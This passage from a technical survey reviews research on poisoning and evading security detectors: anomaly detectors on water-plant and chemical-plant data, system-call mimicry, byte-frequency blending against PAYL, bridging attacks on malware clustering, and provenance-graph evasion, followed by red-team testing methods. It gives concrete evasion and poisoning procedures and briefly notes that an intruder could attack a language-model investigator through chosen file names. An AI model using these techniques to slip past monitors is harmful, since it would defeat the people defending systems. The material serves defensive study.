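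With either method, the detector may start raising alerts on normal data. The attacker then sends clean data until the alerts stop. Each poison sample must also be long, because the detector's windows overlap, so one altered reading appears in several of them and has to look plausible in each. In the tests on artificial signals, each poison sample lasted two full cycles, and the original training data contained only 20.

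### Why the 2020 conclusion did not last

The main data come from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) were recorded every second for seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks.

Kravchik and Shabtai found no poison that would hide any of ten of these attacks at full strength. When they reduced the size of the false readings, they succeeded with four. One of the four didn't need any poison because the weakened attack was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold blocked that attack, and adding two more sensors to the model blocked the other three. They concluded that such detectors resist poisoning better than image classifiers do, perhaps because the laws of physics tie the readings together.

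A year later, Kravchik and colleagues successfully poisoned the detector for seven of the same attacks. The false readings differed from the true ones by 83% to 100% of the sensor's normal range. The table gives the number of poison samples the step-by-step method needed.

| SWaT attack | False water level | 2020 result | 2021, windows of 2 readings | 2021, windows of 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
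| 3 | Rises slowly | Failed | 1* | 8* |
| 7 | Far too high | Failed | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | Falls slowly | Worked at reduced size | 3* | Failed* |
| 31 | Too low | No poison needed at reduced size | 11* | 39* |
| 32 | Far too high | Failed | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | Too high | Worked at reduced size | 2 | 19 |
| 36 | Far too low | Worked at reduced size | 1 | 32 |

(Asterisks mark a stricter threshold of 0.1. The others used 0.2.)

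The step-by-step method succeeded in 25 of 28 tests across four window lengths, and back-gradient optimisation succeeded in 20. The 2022 paper added two datasets. Results were similar on BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network. On WADI, a physical test plant for water distribution, the step-by-step method failed only with windows of 30. Back-gradient optimisation succeeded every time on WADI but needed 18 to 135 samples.

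Several things changed between the papers, so it is hard to isolate one reason for the reversal. The recordings contain only the false readings from each attack, and nobody outside the plant knows what the sensors would otherwise have shown, so the 2020 search for poison began from readings close to the attack itself. In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues applied each attack to a clean recording, which let them start from the true signal. This is closer to the position of a real attacker, who controls the sensor and can see its true reading. However, the attacks in the later tests were reconstructions and may have been milder than the originals.

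The results undermine the advice to add more sensors. For attacks 33 and 36, the 2021 detector used the same four signals that had blocked poisoning in 2020, and one or two samples were enough to poison it. The 2020 paper also reported that no amount of poison could hide a large attack on an artificial signal. The later papers found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost anything its final layer could output.

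### When the attacker's copy is slightly wrong

All these attackers know the detector exactly. Kravchik and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using artificial signals.

The poison often still worked when the operator trained the same network with a different optimisation method. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against the original detector in the results table, 13 also worked with one alternative method and 9 with another. The paper's text gives lower rates, 40% and 28%, apparently because it divides by 32 instead of 16. Poison built for short windows usually worked on longer ones, but the reverse usually failed.

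Poison built for the autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 combinations tested. It reduced that network's error on the planned attack by a similar amount, but not below the threshold. Keeping the detector's design secret may therefore delay an attacker, but a patient one could perhaps compensate by making poison that reduces the error more than the autoencoder requires.

### A plant that reacts

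In a real plant, the controllers respond to poisoned sensor readings, which changes the readings from other sensors, and the detector may flag those changes. Adding poison to a recording of a plant doesn't cause these changes.

Kravchik and colleagues studied this using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 controllers. They chose a simulator because the research took thousands of runs and attacking a real plant could cause overheating or overflows. The attacker wants to force a shutdown that seems to come from somewhere other than the tampered sensor.

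In one attack, a sensor overstates the flow out of the separator vessel for nearly three hours. The controller closes a valve until the reported flow looks right, which leaves the true flow much too low. When the attacker stops, the sensor suddenly reports the true flow. The controller opens the valve, liquid surges into the next vessel, and the plant shuts down because the level there is too high.

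The poison disturbs the plant in similar ways, which causes two problems. First, the poison will raise an alert unless the attacker knows how the other sensors will respond. Kravchik and colleagues trained a neural network to predict those responses. Second, poison can shut the plant down too early. After four doses, even weaker attacks caused shutdowns. The researchers therefore trained another model to estimate the chance of a shutdown at any moment. The attacker typically sends poison only when the chance is below 40% and launches the attack only when it is above 80%.

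With these additions, the step-by-step method worked for all four attacks. Without poison, the attacks triggered 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts. After 4 to 11 poison samples, three of them triggered none. The separator attack still triggered 71, but only after the false readings had stopped and just before the shutdown, too late to be a useful warning. Back-gradient optimisation was too erratic to use in the simulator.

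The plant's reactions made poisoning much more laborious but didn't prevent it. The attacker in these tests could rehearse as often as they liked, and the data for predicting shutdowns included between 518 and 19,537 trial runs per attack. An intruder at a real plant would need an equally accurate simulator, since nobody can cause hundreds of practice shutdowns unnoticed. Kravchik and colleagues also ran the detector only after each simulated attack, retraining and testing it on a recording of the run.

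### The missing operator

None of these experiments included people watching the system. Rubinstein and colleagues thought that 30% more traffic would probably attract attention, and Kravchik and colleagues thought that long attacks on a plant probably would too, but neither group tested this. A network engineer who sees steady growth on one route might call the customer, upgrade the link or do nothing. Each response would affect the attack differently, and recorded data can't show which is most likely.

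Staff could also help the attacker by accident. The experiments assume that flagged data never enter the training set. In practice, an engineer may look at an alert, find nothing wrong and approve the data for retraining. That would let in stronger poison than the automatic rule allows.

Another limitation of recorded traffic is that it doesn't change in response to the chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues kept the chaff within each link's capacity, but on a busy live link other senders might still slow down, which would change the pattern the attacker was trying to shape.

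### Telling drift from poison

Suppose the reading from a water-level sensor rises by 1% a week. Either deposits on the sensor or an attacker could cause this. Because the data would be identical in both cases, no algorithm that uses only the readings can determine the cause.

Retraining only on data that raised no alert is the usual safeguard, but it doesn't help much because it is designed to let in gradual changes. Operators can't simply stop retraining either. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study in which a detector trained on one recording from a test plant was useless on a later recording from the same plant.

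Drift can also hinder the attacker. If the plant changes during the attack, earlier poison may lose its effect, which is one reason Kravchik and colleagues limited their searches to 300 rounds.

Most of the suggested defences make the detector stricter. A lower threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps, and a low enough threshold stops some attacks. On the SWaT recordings, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. But those recordings include only seven days of normal operation. Over several months, legitimate changes might exceed such a low threshold, and the detector would then exclude them from retraining and stop adapting.

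Longer windows hurt detection less. Lengthening the window from one reading to 40 reduced the F1 score on SWaT only from 0.846 to 0.824, and attackers usually needed more poison. Running two detectors with different windows also looks promising. On an artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 samples to poison a detector with short windows, 5 for one with long windows, and 62 to poison both at once. All of these measures delay the attacker, which helps most when someone is likely to discover the tampering in the meantime.

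Bhargava tried to detect poisoning from the drift it causes. This revealed attacks but also made the anomaly detector less accurate, possibly because some of the drift was legitimate.

An operator can at least make slow changes visible by comparing the current model or its data with an old copy. Traffic that grows by 5% a week is only ever 5% above the previous week's level, but after ten weeks it is 63% above where it started. The comparison can't show whether the growth is malicious, so someone has to find the cause. A second sensor may not help, because related sensors often share a location and a supplier, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, and an attacker who can reach one can probably reach the others. For a water tank, the most reliable check may be to measure the level by hand.

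## Attacks on complete security tools

Most of the experiments so far altered numbers, such as pixel values, sensor readings or the positions of points. Attacking a complete security tool requires altering a program or network packet without breaking it.

Suppose a detector describes each program by three numbers: how many files it opens, how many it writes to and how many kilobytes it sends. Backup programs have values near (10, 8, 500), and a program that steals documents has (3, 1, 500). A search for a small change that evades the detector might return (3, 8, 500). No ordinary program can write to eight files after opening only three, because it must open a file before writing to it. Biggio and colleagues use the term *inverting the feature mapping* for the task of finding a real object with a given list of features.

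The mapping also discards information, which helps the attacker. The detector in this example can't distinguish 500 kilobytes of backups from 500 kilobytes of stolen documents. If the thief's program opens seven more files and writes harmless text to them, its features become (10, 8, 500) and it still steals the documents. Adding harmless activity is usually safer for the attacker than removing activity the attack needs, and every attack in this section relies on such additions to some extent.

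### Hiding an attack among system calls

Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. A detector called pH records the sequences of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use. It later counts any other sequence as a mismatch and slows the program down as mismatches accumulate.

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied how an attack could get past pH. For example, a detector might check pairs of consecutive system calls. If the normal sequence is open, read, write, close, open, read, close, its database contains the pairs open–read, read–write, write–close, close–open and read–close. An attack that opens a file and immediately writes to it produces the pair open–write, which is a mismatch. If the attacker inserts a read between the two calls and ignores the result, the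 attack still writes to the file but produces only the normal pairs open–read and read–write.

Wagner and Soto turned this into an exact test. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible if and only if some sequence belongs to both sets, or A ∩ M ≠ ∅. If the attack needs the calls M₁ to Mₙ in order, M contains every sequence of the form:

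N\* M₁ N\* M₂ N\* … N\* Mₙ N\*

N is the set of calls that the attacker can make without affecting the attack, and N\* means any number of them, including none. Nearly every system call was in N. A finite-state machine can represent each of the two sets of sequences, so a standard algorithm either finds a sequence they share or proves there is none. This took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's tests.

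"Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems" (Wagner and Soto, 2002) tested pH, a tool that flags sequences of system calls it did not see in training. Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file-transfer server by running hundreds of downloads over two days, then chose a published attack script that pH detected. Their first search found no way to disguise the script, because it needed three calls that the server never made in normal use. They rewrote the attack to avoid those calls while still giving the intruder a hidden administrator account. The new version needed eight calls, and the search hid them in a sequence of about 135 that caused no mismatches, so making pH less tolerant of mismatches would not have caught it.

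The first search proved that no padded version of the original attack could pass, but the proof covered only the variations that Wagner and Soto had put into M. After a few hours of work with the search program, they found another way to do similar harm.

The researchers checked the disguised attack's sequence against the learned database with a stricter detector related to pH, which accepted it, but they never ran the attack. They also tested only one script, one server program and one version of Linux. The study shows that pH's model of normal behaviour includes a harmful sequence, but not how often a real intruder could inject enough code to carry one out, or how well the intruder could guess the database on another machine.

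Wagner and Soto recommend that detectors also check whether each call succeeds and what its arguments are, such as which file a program opens. pH ignored both, which is why so many calls could serve as padding. Even these checks would miss harm that needs no unusual calls. One of their examples is a compromised mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive.

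### Matching the bytes in normal traffic

PAYL, a detector for network packets, learns how often each byte value appears in normal packets of a given length. If f(x) is the average frequency of the value x, σ(x) is its standard deviation and g(x) is its frequency in a new packet, the anomaly score is:

Σ |g(x) − f(x)| / (σ(x) + α)

The constant α prevents division by zero. Web requests are mostly printable text, while machine code contains many other byte values, so a packet carrying code usually gets a high score.

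In 2006, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, described how to give such a packet a normal score. The attacker encodes the code in bytes that are common in normal traffic, adds a short decoder, and fills the rest of the packet with padding that corrects the frequencies. The amount of padding depends on the byte that the encoded attack overuses most. If h(x) is the frequency of x in the encoded attack, and L is the attack's length, the final length is:

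δL, where δ = max h(x)/f(x)

Suppose normal traffic is 40% a, 40% b and 20% c, and a 100-byte encoded attack is half a and half b. Then δ is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and adding 25 bytes of c produces exactly the normal frequencies. Fogla and colleagues prove that no shorter padding can do this.

A second version of PAYL counts pairs of adjacent bytes, which captures some of their order. Fogla and colleagues prove that finding a same-length encoding that uses only normal pairs is NP-complete, so it may be impractical in the worst case. This difficulty gave little protection, because the attacker needs only a low enough anomaly score, and a fast approximate method achieved that.

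They tested both versions on 15 days of web traffic to their university department. PAYL learned from the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and the attacker learned from the last day. The attacker's estimate of the normal profile settled after only 8 to 40 packets, depending on the packet length and the version of PAYL.

The attack targeted a real flaw in Windows Media Services. Fogla and colleagues disguised it with CLET, an existing tool that also pads packets to resemble normal traffic, and PAYL detected every copy. Their own method split the attack across several packets to leave more room for padding in each. The table shows the fewest packets the attack needed to evade PAYL, for the version that counts single bytes and the one that counts byte pairs.

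| Share of normal packets flagged | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Five 730-byte packets were enough for the attack even when the detector flagged one normal packet in ten, a false alarm rate few operators could tolerate. Counting pairs raised the scores of both attacks and normal packets, so the threshold had to rise too.

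The table is based on anomaly scores and does not measure successful break-ins. The scenario also favours the attacker, who knows which detector the target uses and already controls a machine that exchanges traffic with it. Fogla and colleagues add that a tool looking for executable code inside packets might still catch the attack.

The most interesting defence Fogla and colleagues suggest is to choose a distance at random, keep it secret, and count pairs of bytes that far apart. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker who knew the whole algorithm still wouldn't know which frequencies to match. A detector could combine several such distances, though each one adds overhead. Fogla and colleagues had only preliminary results for this defence.

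### Poisoning a malware-clustering tool

Malheur is an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. It runs each sample in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the sample does. It then represents the sample as a vector with a 1 for each action that occurred and a 0 for each that did not, and scales the vector to length 1 so that it can fairly compare samples that perform many actions with samples that perform few. Finally, it groups the vectors using hierarchical clustering.

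Biggio and colleagues attacked Malheur in 2014 by bridging. In their earlier experiments they could place a new point midway between two clusters, but with Malheur a midpoint would often require half an action. So they copied a real malware sample and added actions from a sample in the neighbouring cluster until the copy was about equally far from both. They never removed an action, because the malware might need it.

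Suppose one sample performs the actions a, b, c and d, and another performs c, d, e and f. After scaling, the distance between them is 1. A new sample that performs all six actions is 0.61 from each. Biggio and colleagues' two datasets had average cutoffs of 0.63 and 0.49. At a cutoff of 0.63, the new sample links the other two into one cluster. At 0.49, the attacker needs a chain of three new samples: one with the first sample's actions plus e, one with all six actions, and one with the second sample's actions plus b. No step is longer than 0.46, so each falls within the cutoff.

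One dataset contained 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009, and the other contained 657 samples from five families common in 2013. Biggio and colleagues used half of each dataset to set the cutoff and attacked the other half. On the older malware, adding 2%, or about 30 files, reduced 40 clusters to 5, and adding 5% left a single cluster. They say that 3% can completely subvert the clustering. Random additions had almost no effect, as in their earlier malware experiment.

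One variant of the attack chose its samples using the true malware families. It did about as well as the versions that only tried to change the grouping, so an attacker doesn't need to know the true families to do this kind of damage.

The attack was weaker on the 2013 malware. It stopped making progress before all the clusters had merged, because the remaining candidates were too far from the samples they were meant to connect. Biggio and colleagues suggest that this was because the attacker had fewer features to work with, but the difference was small (78 versus 85).

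Even so, they may have understated the damage. They interpret a distance of 250 between the groupings before and after the attack as 250 changed pairs of samples. But the distance is the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, so 250 would mean about 31,000 changed pairs out of 54,000.

Biggio and colleagues argue that the altered malware would still work because all its original instructions remain. This is plausible, but they changed lists of features and don't report running any altered programs. An added action might crash a program before it performs its other actions. However, the poison may not need to work well. They point out that it only has to look malicious enough for someone to collect it, and the broken ransomware variants that McAfee's researchers found on VirusTotal had looked malicious enough.

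The settings also made the attack easier. Biggio and colleagues had Malheur record single actions instead of sequences, and turned off a shortcut that first groups samples around a few typical examples. They explain that this shortcut amounts to a round of complete linkage, which would have required a substantially different attack. In tests by Villani and colleagues, complete linkage withstood borrowed attacks much better than single linkage did. Turning the shortcut on might therefore offer some protection, although Biggio and several co-authors published a separate attack on complete linkage in 2014.

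An analyst would notice if 40 malware families suddenly became one. A more careful attacker could merge only two families, so that analysts confuse a new threat with an old one.

### Detectors that see a computer's activity as a graph

Many newer detectors combine a computer's logs into a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are events, such as a process reading a file. If a browser saves a file, someone runs it, and the resulting process contacts an unknown server, the graph connects these events even if they happen hours apart. The detector learns from graphs of normal activity and flags unusual parts of new graphs.

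An intruder can add to this graph by making a compromised process do more, but can't delete events from a well-protected log. Goyal, Han and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding events can be enough to evade detection. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as targeting detectors such as Unicorn, which evaluate whole sections of a graph. The attacker adds activity around the malicious part so that the whole section resembles a normal one. *MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this the first practical evasion of a provenance-based detector.

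Suppose 5 of the 20 edges in a section are unusual. If the attacker adds 480 normal edges, the unusual share falls from 25% to 1%, and a detector that summarises the whole section may not flag it. A detector that scores each edge separately still has the same five unusual edges to flag. Yang and colleagues therefore expect the attack to fail against detectors that judge single nodes or edges, and they cite a 2025 benchmark, Velox, in which such detectors were largely unaffected.

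The difference is less clear-cut than this example suggests. Most of these detectors use graph neural networks, which describe each node partly through its neighbours. If an attacker connects a malicious process to many ordinary files, the network's descriptions of both the process and the files change.

### Two tests with different answers

Yang and colleagues tested their detector, ProvFusion, against the attack by Goyal and colleagues. ProvFusion gives each node three scores, for unusual attributes (such as a rare file path), unusual structure and unusual interactions. Seven rules combine the scores in different ways, and ProvFusion flags a node if at least four of them classify it as anomalous.

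The first row of the results table comes from Yang and colleagues' main experiment. They don't name the recording they used, but the scores match CADETS, which has 68 malicious nodes.

| Edges added | Malicious nodes flagged | Normal nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 |

According to Yang and colleagues' own figures, the attack hid two nodes and cut the share of correct alerts from 96% to 39%, although they write that it hid nothing and slightly increased false alarms. The attack still failed, because even with 5,000 added edges, at least one node from each of the three intrusions in the recording ranked above every normal node. An analyst who started at the top of the list would have found all three.

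Sang and colleagues got a very different result when they tested their own detector, MirGuard, and three others that judge single nodes. The table shows F1 scores after they added edges between malicious and normal nodes.

| Detector | No attack | 10% changed | 20% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 0.949 | 0.813 | 0.749 | 0.489 |
| MAGIC | 0.970 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.533 |
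| FLASH | 0.972 | 0.837 | 0.759 | 0.657 |
| MirGuard | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.887 |

The two tests used very different amounts of tampering. Sang and colleagues define the percentage as a share of the entire graph. Their version of CADETS has about 1.6 million nodes and 3.3 million edges, so even 10% means changing more than 160,000 nodes or 330,000 edges. The ProvFusion test added at most 5,000 edges. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that changes on the scale of their test are hard to make unnoticed.

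Their figures also suggest that much of the loss came from false alarms. In the 50% column, MAGIC's precision is 0.334, which limits F1 to about 0.50 even if the detector finds every malicious node, so the reported F1 of 0.533 must contain an error. Still, the two figures are close to consistent only if MAGIC found nearly all the malicious nodes and also flagged many normal ones. The same is true of ThreaTrace, but FLASH's figures imply that it missed about a quarter of the malicious nodes. If these calculations are right, both papers found that added edges often make normal nodes look suspicious. This might help an intruder if it produced too many alerts to check, but ProvFusion raised at most 56, which would be manageable.

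The papers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Sang and colleagues count 12,846 malicious nodes in the CADETS recording and 25,362 in THEIA, while Yang and colleagues count 68 and 129. This probably explains why, without any evasion, MAGIC has a precision of 98% on THEIA in one paper but raises 20 correct alerts and more than 97,000 false ones in the other. In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers who count bulk events such as port scans as malicious, because these events are numerous and improve a detector's scores without showing that it can find the important steps of an intrusion.

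### Whether the attacks were adapted to the defences

A test is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacker does not take the defence into account. For example, the deep clustering defence RUC resisted attacks that were not designed for it but failed against one that was trained to defeat it.

Like the deep clustering models, MirGuard uses contrastive learning, training a neural network on pairs of altered copies of the same graph. The alterations add or remove nodes and edges and swap features, under rules that forbid impossible events such as a file contacting the network by itself. The neural network therefore learns representations that are insensitive to such changes. MirGuard then runs k-means on the representations and scores each node's anomaly as its distance from the nearest centre divided by the average distance in training.

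Sang and colleagues tested five attacks. Three alter the graph that the detector examines, and two poison its training data. These changes are similar to those in MirGuard's training, which gives it an advantage over the other three detectors. They describe no attack that uses MirGuard's own score to decide what to add. An attacker with a copy of the system could try different harmless actions and keep those that move a malicious process closer to a centre.

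Some of the tested changes may also be impossible to make on a real computer. MirGuard describes a node by its type, such as process or file, and two of the attacks change only node features. An intruder can't turn a running process into a file, so it is unclear what those attacks would involve in practice.

Yang and colleagues tested ProvFusion against an attack designed for detectors that judge whole sections of a graph. They acknowledge this and say the next step is to design attacks that deceive single-node and single-edge detectors without creating new anomalies. An attacker might start with the kinds of activity ProvFusion already misses. Even without evasion, it missed 44 of the 68 malicious nodes in CADETS and, across nine recordings, missed one of 17 attack campaigns entirely. In that campaign, one node scored about 0.98 out of 1 on all three measures and still fell just below the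 threshold.

Poisoning could be a greater threat to ProvFusion than mimicry. Each of its seven rules sets its threshold at the highest score in a sample of normal data, so one record in that sample with very high scores on all three measures could raise the thresholds. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the operator collects data and trains the detector in a trusted environment.

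ProvAgent is designed to make mimicry harder by learning what is normal for each process name, file path and connection port. A detector that only checks whether a node acts like a process might accept the program *cat* sending data to the internet, because other processes, such as the web server *nginx*, normally use the network. ProvAgent compares *cat* with earlier behaviour under the same name, which is normally reading files. A team of language-model agents then investigates each alert and searches for related events that the detector missed. Yan and colleagues report a cost of as little as $0.06 a day.

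ProvAgent's threat model includes intruders who imitate normal behaviour. ProvAgent argues that they must still use files, processes and connections to reach their goal, which leaves evidence in the log. Any attack that causes events leaves such evidence, but it is useful only if it looks different from normal activity. Binding behaviour to identity should stop an intruder from making *cat* behave like *nginx*. It offers less protection against the mimicry that Wagner and Soto studied, in which the intruder takes over a server and stays within that server's normal behaviour. An adapted attack on ProvAgent would probably start with this kind of mimicry. It could also target the language models, since an intruder can choose some of the file and process names in their input.

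### From recordings to live systems

Wagner and Soto wrote in 2002 that it was not clear how serious a threat mimicry would be in practice, and later experiments have not resolved this. Wagner and Soto kept their test machine disconnected from the network. Fogla and colleagues compared packets with recorded traffic, Biggio and colleagues altered lists of features, and the tests of ProvFusion and MirGuard altered recorded graphs. No attacker in these experiments faced a live tool whose operators could investigate an alert, change the settings or disconnect a machine.

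The provenance recordings come closest to real use. The US defence research agency DARPA organised exercises in 2018 and 2019 in which red teams broke into working computers while ordinary activity continued. Their intrusions had to work, unlike most of the altered samples in this section. But the exercises took place years before anyone built ProvFusion, MirGuard or ProvAgent, so the red teams can't have tried to evade these detectors. A detector's success on these recordings shows that it can find intruders who don't know about it.

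Some evidence about real attackers comes from the tools they share. Wagner and Soto picked the script they studied more or less at random, and it automatically tried to escape from a common Linux safeguard that restricts a program to one part of the file system. They found the same code in many other attack scripts and concluded that attackers routinely build in countermeasures once a protection is widespread enough, even if it is weak. CLET, a tool more relevant to anomaly detection, padded attacks to resemble normal traffic. It was published in 2003, three years before the study by Fogla and colleagues. PAYL could still detect its output, but CLET's developers, who were not involved in the research on PAYL, had already thought byte frequencies worth imitating.

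## How to test a system that has no correct answers

The researchers who attacked PAYL and MirGuard knew which packets and events were malicious, so they could count the ones each detector missed. A red team testing a working malware-clustering service or anomaly detector usually doesn't have this information. Software testers call this the oracle problem; an oracle is any way to check that a program's output is correct.

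### Changes that should make no difference

A tester can use metamorphic testing to check a program without knowing the correct outputs. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x), so a program that calculates sines has a fault if it gives different results for x and π − x.

In *METTLE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to clustering by writing down 11 relations that users would expect to hold. For example, reordering the data, rotating the axes or adding one very distant point should not change how the original points are grouped. They tried the relations on six clustering programs from Weka, an open-source toolkit, using 100 small artificial datasets for each test. Most had three well-separated groups.

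The table shows the share of datasets on which at least one point ended up in an unexpected cluster. The figure in brackets is the average share of points affected on those datasets.

| Program | Reorder the data | Rotate the axes | Add a distant point |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 5% (19.4%) | 57% (3.8%) | 11% (11.5%) |
| X-means | 8% (11.8%) | 54% (2.4%) | 12% (11.8%) |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0% | 9% (3.8%) | 39% (2.0%) |
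| Average linkage | 0% | 47% (16.2%) | 0% |
| Farthest-first | 90% (7.4%) | 91% (15.8%) | 92% (7.9%) |
| DBSCAN | 8% (1.1%) | 61% (8.5%) | 10% (2.0%) |

(X-means is a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself. Expectation-maximisation fits a statistical distribution to each cluster. Farthest-first starts from a random point and keeps picking the point furthest from those it already has as the next centre.)

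A broken relation does not always mean there is a bug. Reordering the data changed the output of k-means because it changed the starting centres, which is normal behaviour for k-means. When Xie and colleagues kept the starting centres the same, reordering had no effect. Average linkage merges the closest groups whatever order the data arrive in, so if reordering had changed its output, they would have had reason to suspect the code.

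The rotation results are more surprising, because k-means uses only distances and rotation doesn't change them. Xie and colleagues found the cause in Weka's source code, which rescales every feature to the same range before measuring distances. Rotation changes each feature's original range, so the rescaled distances change too. A red team should note when a service rescales its data this way, because an attacker who submits one enormous file then squeezes all the others into a small part of the range, and a fixed distance threshold may merge them.

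The last column is close to a security test, since adding one extreme point is the crudest attack on k-means. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Xie and colleagues changed the number of clusters for average linkage and farthest-first in this test, presumably to leave room for the new point, while k-means still had to return three.

Metamorphic tests also work on anomaly detectors. A tester who has one real attack can add harmless activity to it and check that the anomaly score doesn't fall. The tester needs no labels for the rest of the data. Most of the detectors that attackers have evaded through mimicry would fail this test.

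A useless system can still pass, such as a program that puts every point into a single cluster and so gives the same result however the data is reordered or rotated. The tester also has to think of the right relations, and a relation that holds for 100 random changes may fail for the one change an attacker would choose.

### Measuring ordinary instability first

In the reordering test, the clusters changed in five of the 100 datasets even though there was no attacker. In two of them, 47% and 48% of the points changed cluster, and in the other three, fewer than 1% did. So if a red team adds files to a collection, reruns k-means and finds that 47% of the original files have changed cluster, the added files may not be the cause.

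A few repeat runs would probably not have revealed this. If 2% of harmless reruns cause a large change, a tester who does 20 of them has a two in three chance of seeing no large change. If the tester does 99 harmless runs and the attack does more damage than all of them, a harmless change of the same kind would have had only a one in 100 chance of doing so.

Besides reordering, harmless changes include the new files that a live collection receives every day, which change how old files are grouped without anyone intending it. The closest comparison for an attack that adds 50 files is therefore 50 ordinary new files from the same source. A second comparison, using 50 files with random changes as large as the attacker's, shows whether the attacker's specific changes matter or any changes of that size would have the same effect.

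Biggio and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared bridging with random points. They kept the most damaging of several random points, so the control had as many tries as the attack. This matters because repeated tries find extreme results by luck. If one random change has a 5% chance of doing serious damage, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will.

Real files make a tougher control than points scattered at random, which rarely land near any cluster when the data have many features.

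The tester should also choose the measure of damage before seeing the results. Biggio and colleagues counted how many pieces each original cluster split into and how many original clusters merged into each final one. Both counts equal 1 if the clustering doesn't change.

| Points added | Malware, split | Malware, merge | Bananas, split | Bananas, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
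| Best of several random | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 2.76 | 1.12 | 3.85 | 1.22 |

The attack was far more harmful than random points by the split measure, but on both datasets the best random points did more harm than the attack by the merge measure. A tester who computed both measures and reported only the more striking result could have concluded that either the attack or the random points were more harmful.

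Even with good controls, comparing the output before and after an attack can show only that the grouping changed, not that it got worse. It also misses damage that appears later. For example, the attack in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* aims to leave results on clean images normal, so a tester who compared only those results would find little wrong.

### A better score for a worse clustering

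Internal quality indices seem to offer a way to judge whether a grouping is good, because they need only the data and the clusters. The silhouette compares a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The Davies-Bouldin index compares clusters in pairs. It adds the spread of the two clusters, meaning the average distance of each cluster's points from its centre, and divides by the distance between the two centres. It then takes the highest ratio for each cluster and averages these ratios, so lower is better.

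Nine files come from three malware families, with sizes 1, 2 and 3 in the first, 6, 7 and 8 in the second, and 20, 21 and 22 in the third. Single linkage with a cut at 2.5 finds all three families. An attacker then adds a file of size 4.5, which is 1.5 away from both 3 and 6, so the first two families merge. The table shows the scores for the original nine files before and after the attack.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
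|---|---|---|
| Clusters | {1, 2, 3}, {6, 7, 8}, {20, 21, 22} | {1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8}, {20, 21, 22} |
| Silhouette (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ARI with the true families | 1 | 0.5 |

Both indices improve even though the attack has succeeded completely. They give better scores to compact clusters with wide gaps between them, and the gap between 8 and 20 is much wider than the one between 3 and 6. An operator who used either index to choose between two and three clusters would have merged the families even without an attack.

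Xie and colleagues add that noise, uneven density and skewed data all affect internal indices. A sudden rise or fall in an index is still worth investigating, but a tester can't treat a good value as evidence that no attack took place.

### Stable under noise, fragile under attack

Resampling tests whether slightly different data would have produced the same clusters. The bootstrap draws a new dataset of the same size from the original points, so some points appear more than once and others not at all. Jittering adds a little random noise to every point. If the clusters stay largely the same across many such changes, the tester has some reason to think that they reflect the source of the data rather than chance features of one sample.

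Single linkage passes two tests on the nine files. If the tester leaves out any one file, the groups stay the same. They also stay the same if every file's size shifts by up to 0.2 in either direction, because the gap between the first two families stays above 2.5. But adding one file of size 4.5 merges those two families.

Biggio and colleagues warned in 2013 that research on the stability of clustering assumes random noise, while an attacker aims each change at the algorithm. In their experiment on handwritten digits, two well-placed images broke up clusters that random points left intact.

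Resampling is more useful for finding an attack that has already happened. Once the file at 4.5 is in the collection, a tester can leave out each of the ten files in turn. The grouping changes only when that file is missing, which identifies it as the bridge. An attacker can defeat this check by adding a second file at 4.6, because the clusters then stay merged whichever file the tester removes. Clustering random halves of the data would leave out both bridges about a quarter of the time, but it would also leave out many genuine files and might split real families.

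### Planting anomalies in real data

If nobody knows which records are malicious, a tester can add some that are. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a large DARPA-funded exercise of this kind. The data came from monitoring software on the computers of about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation, which recorded roughly 5.5 million actions a day across logins, files, emails, printing and web use.

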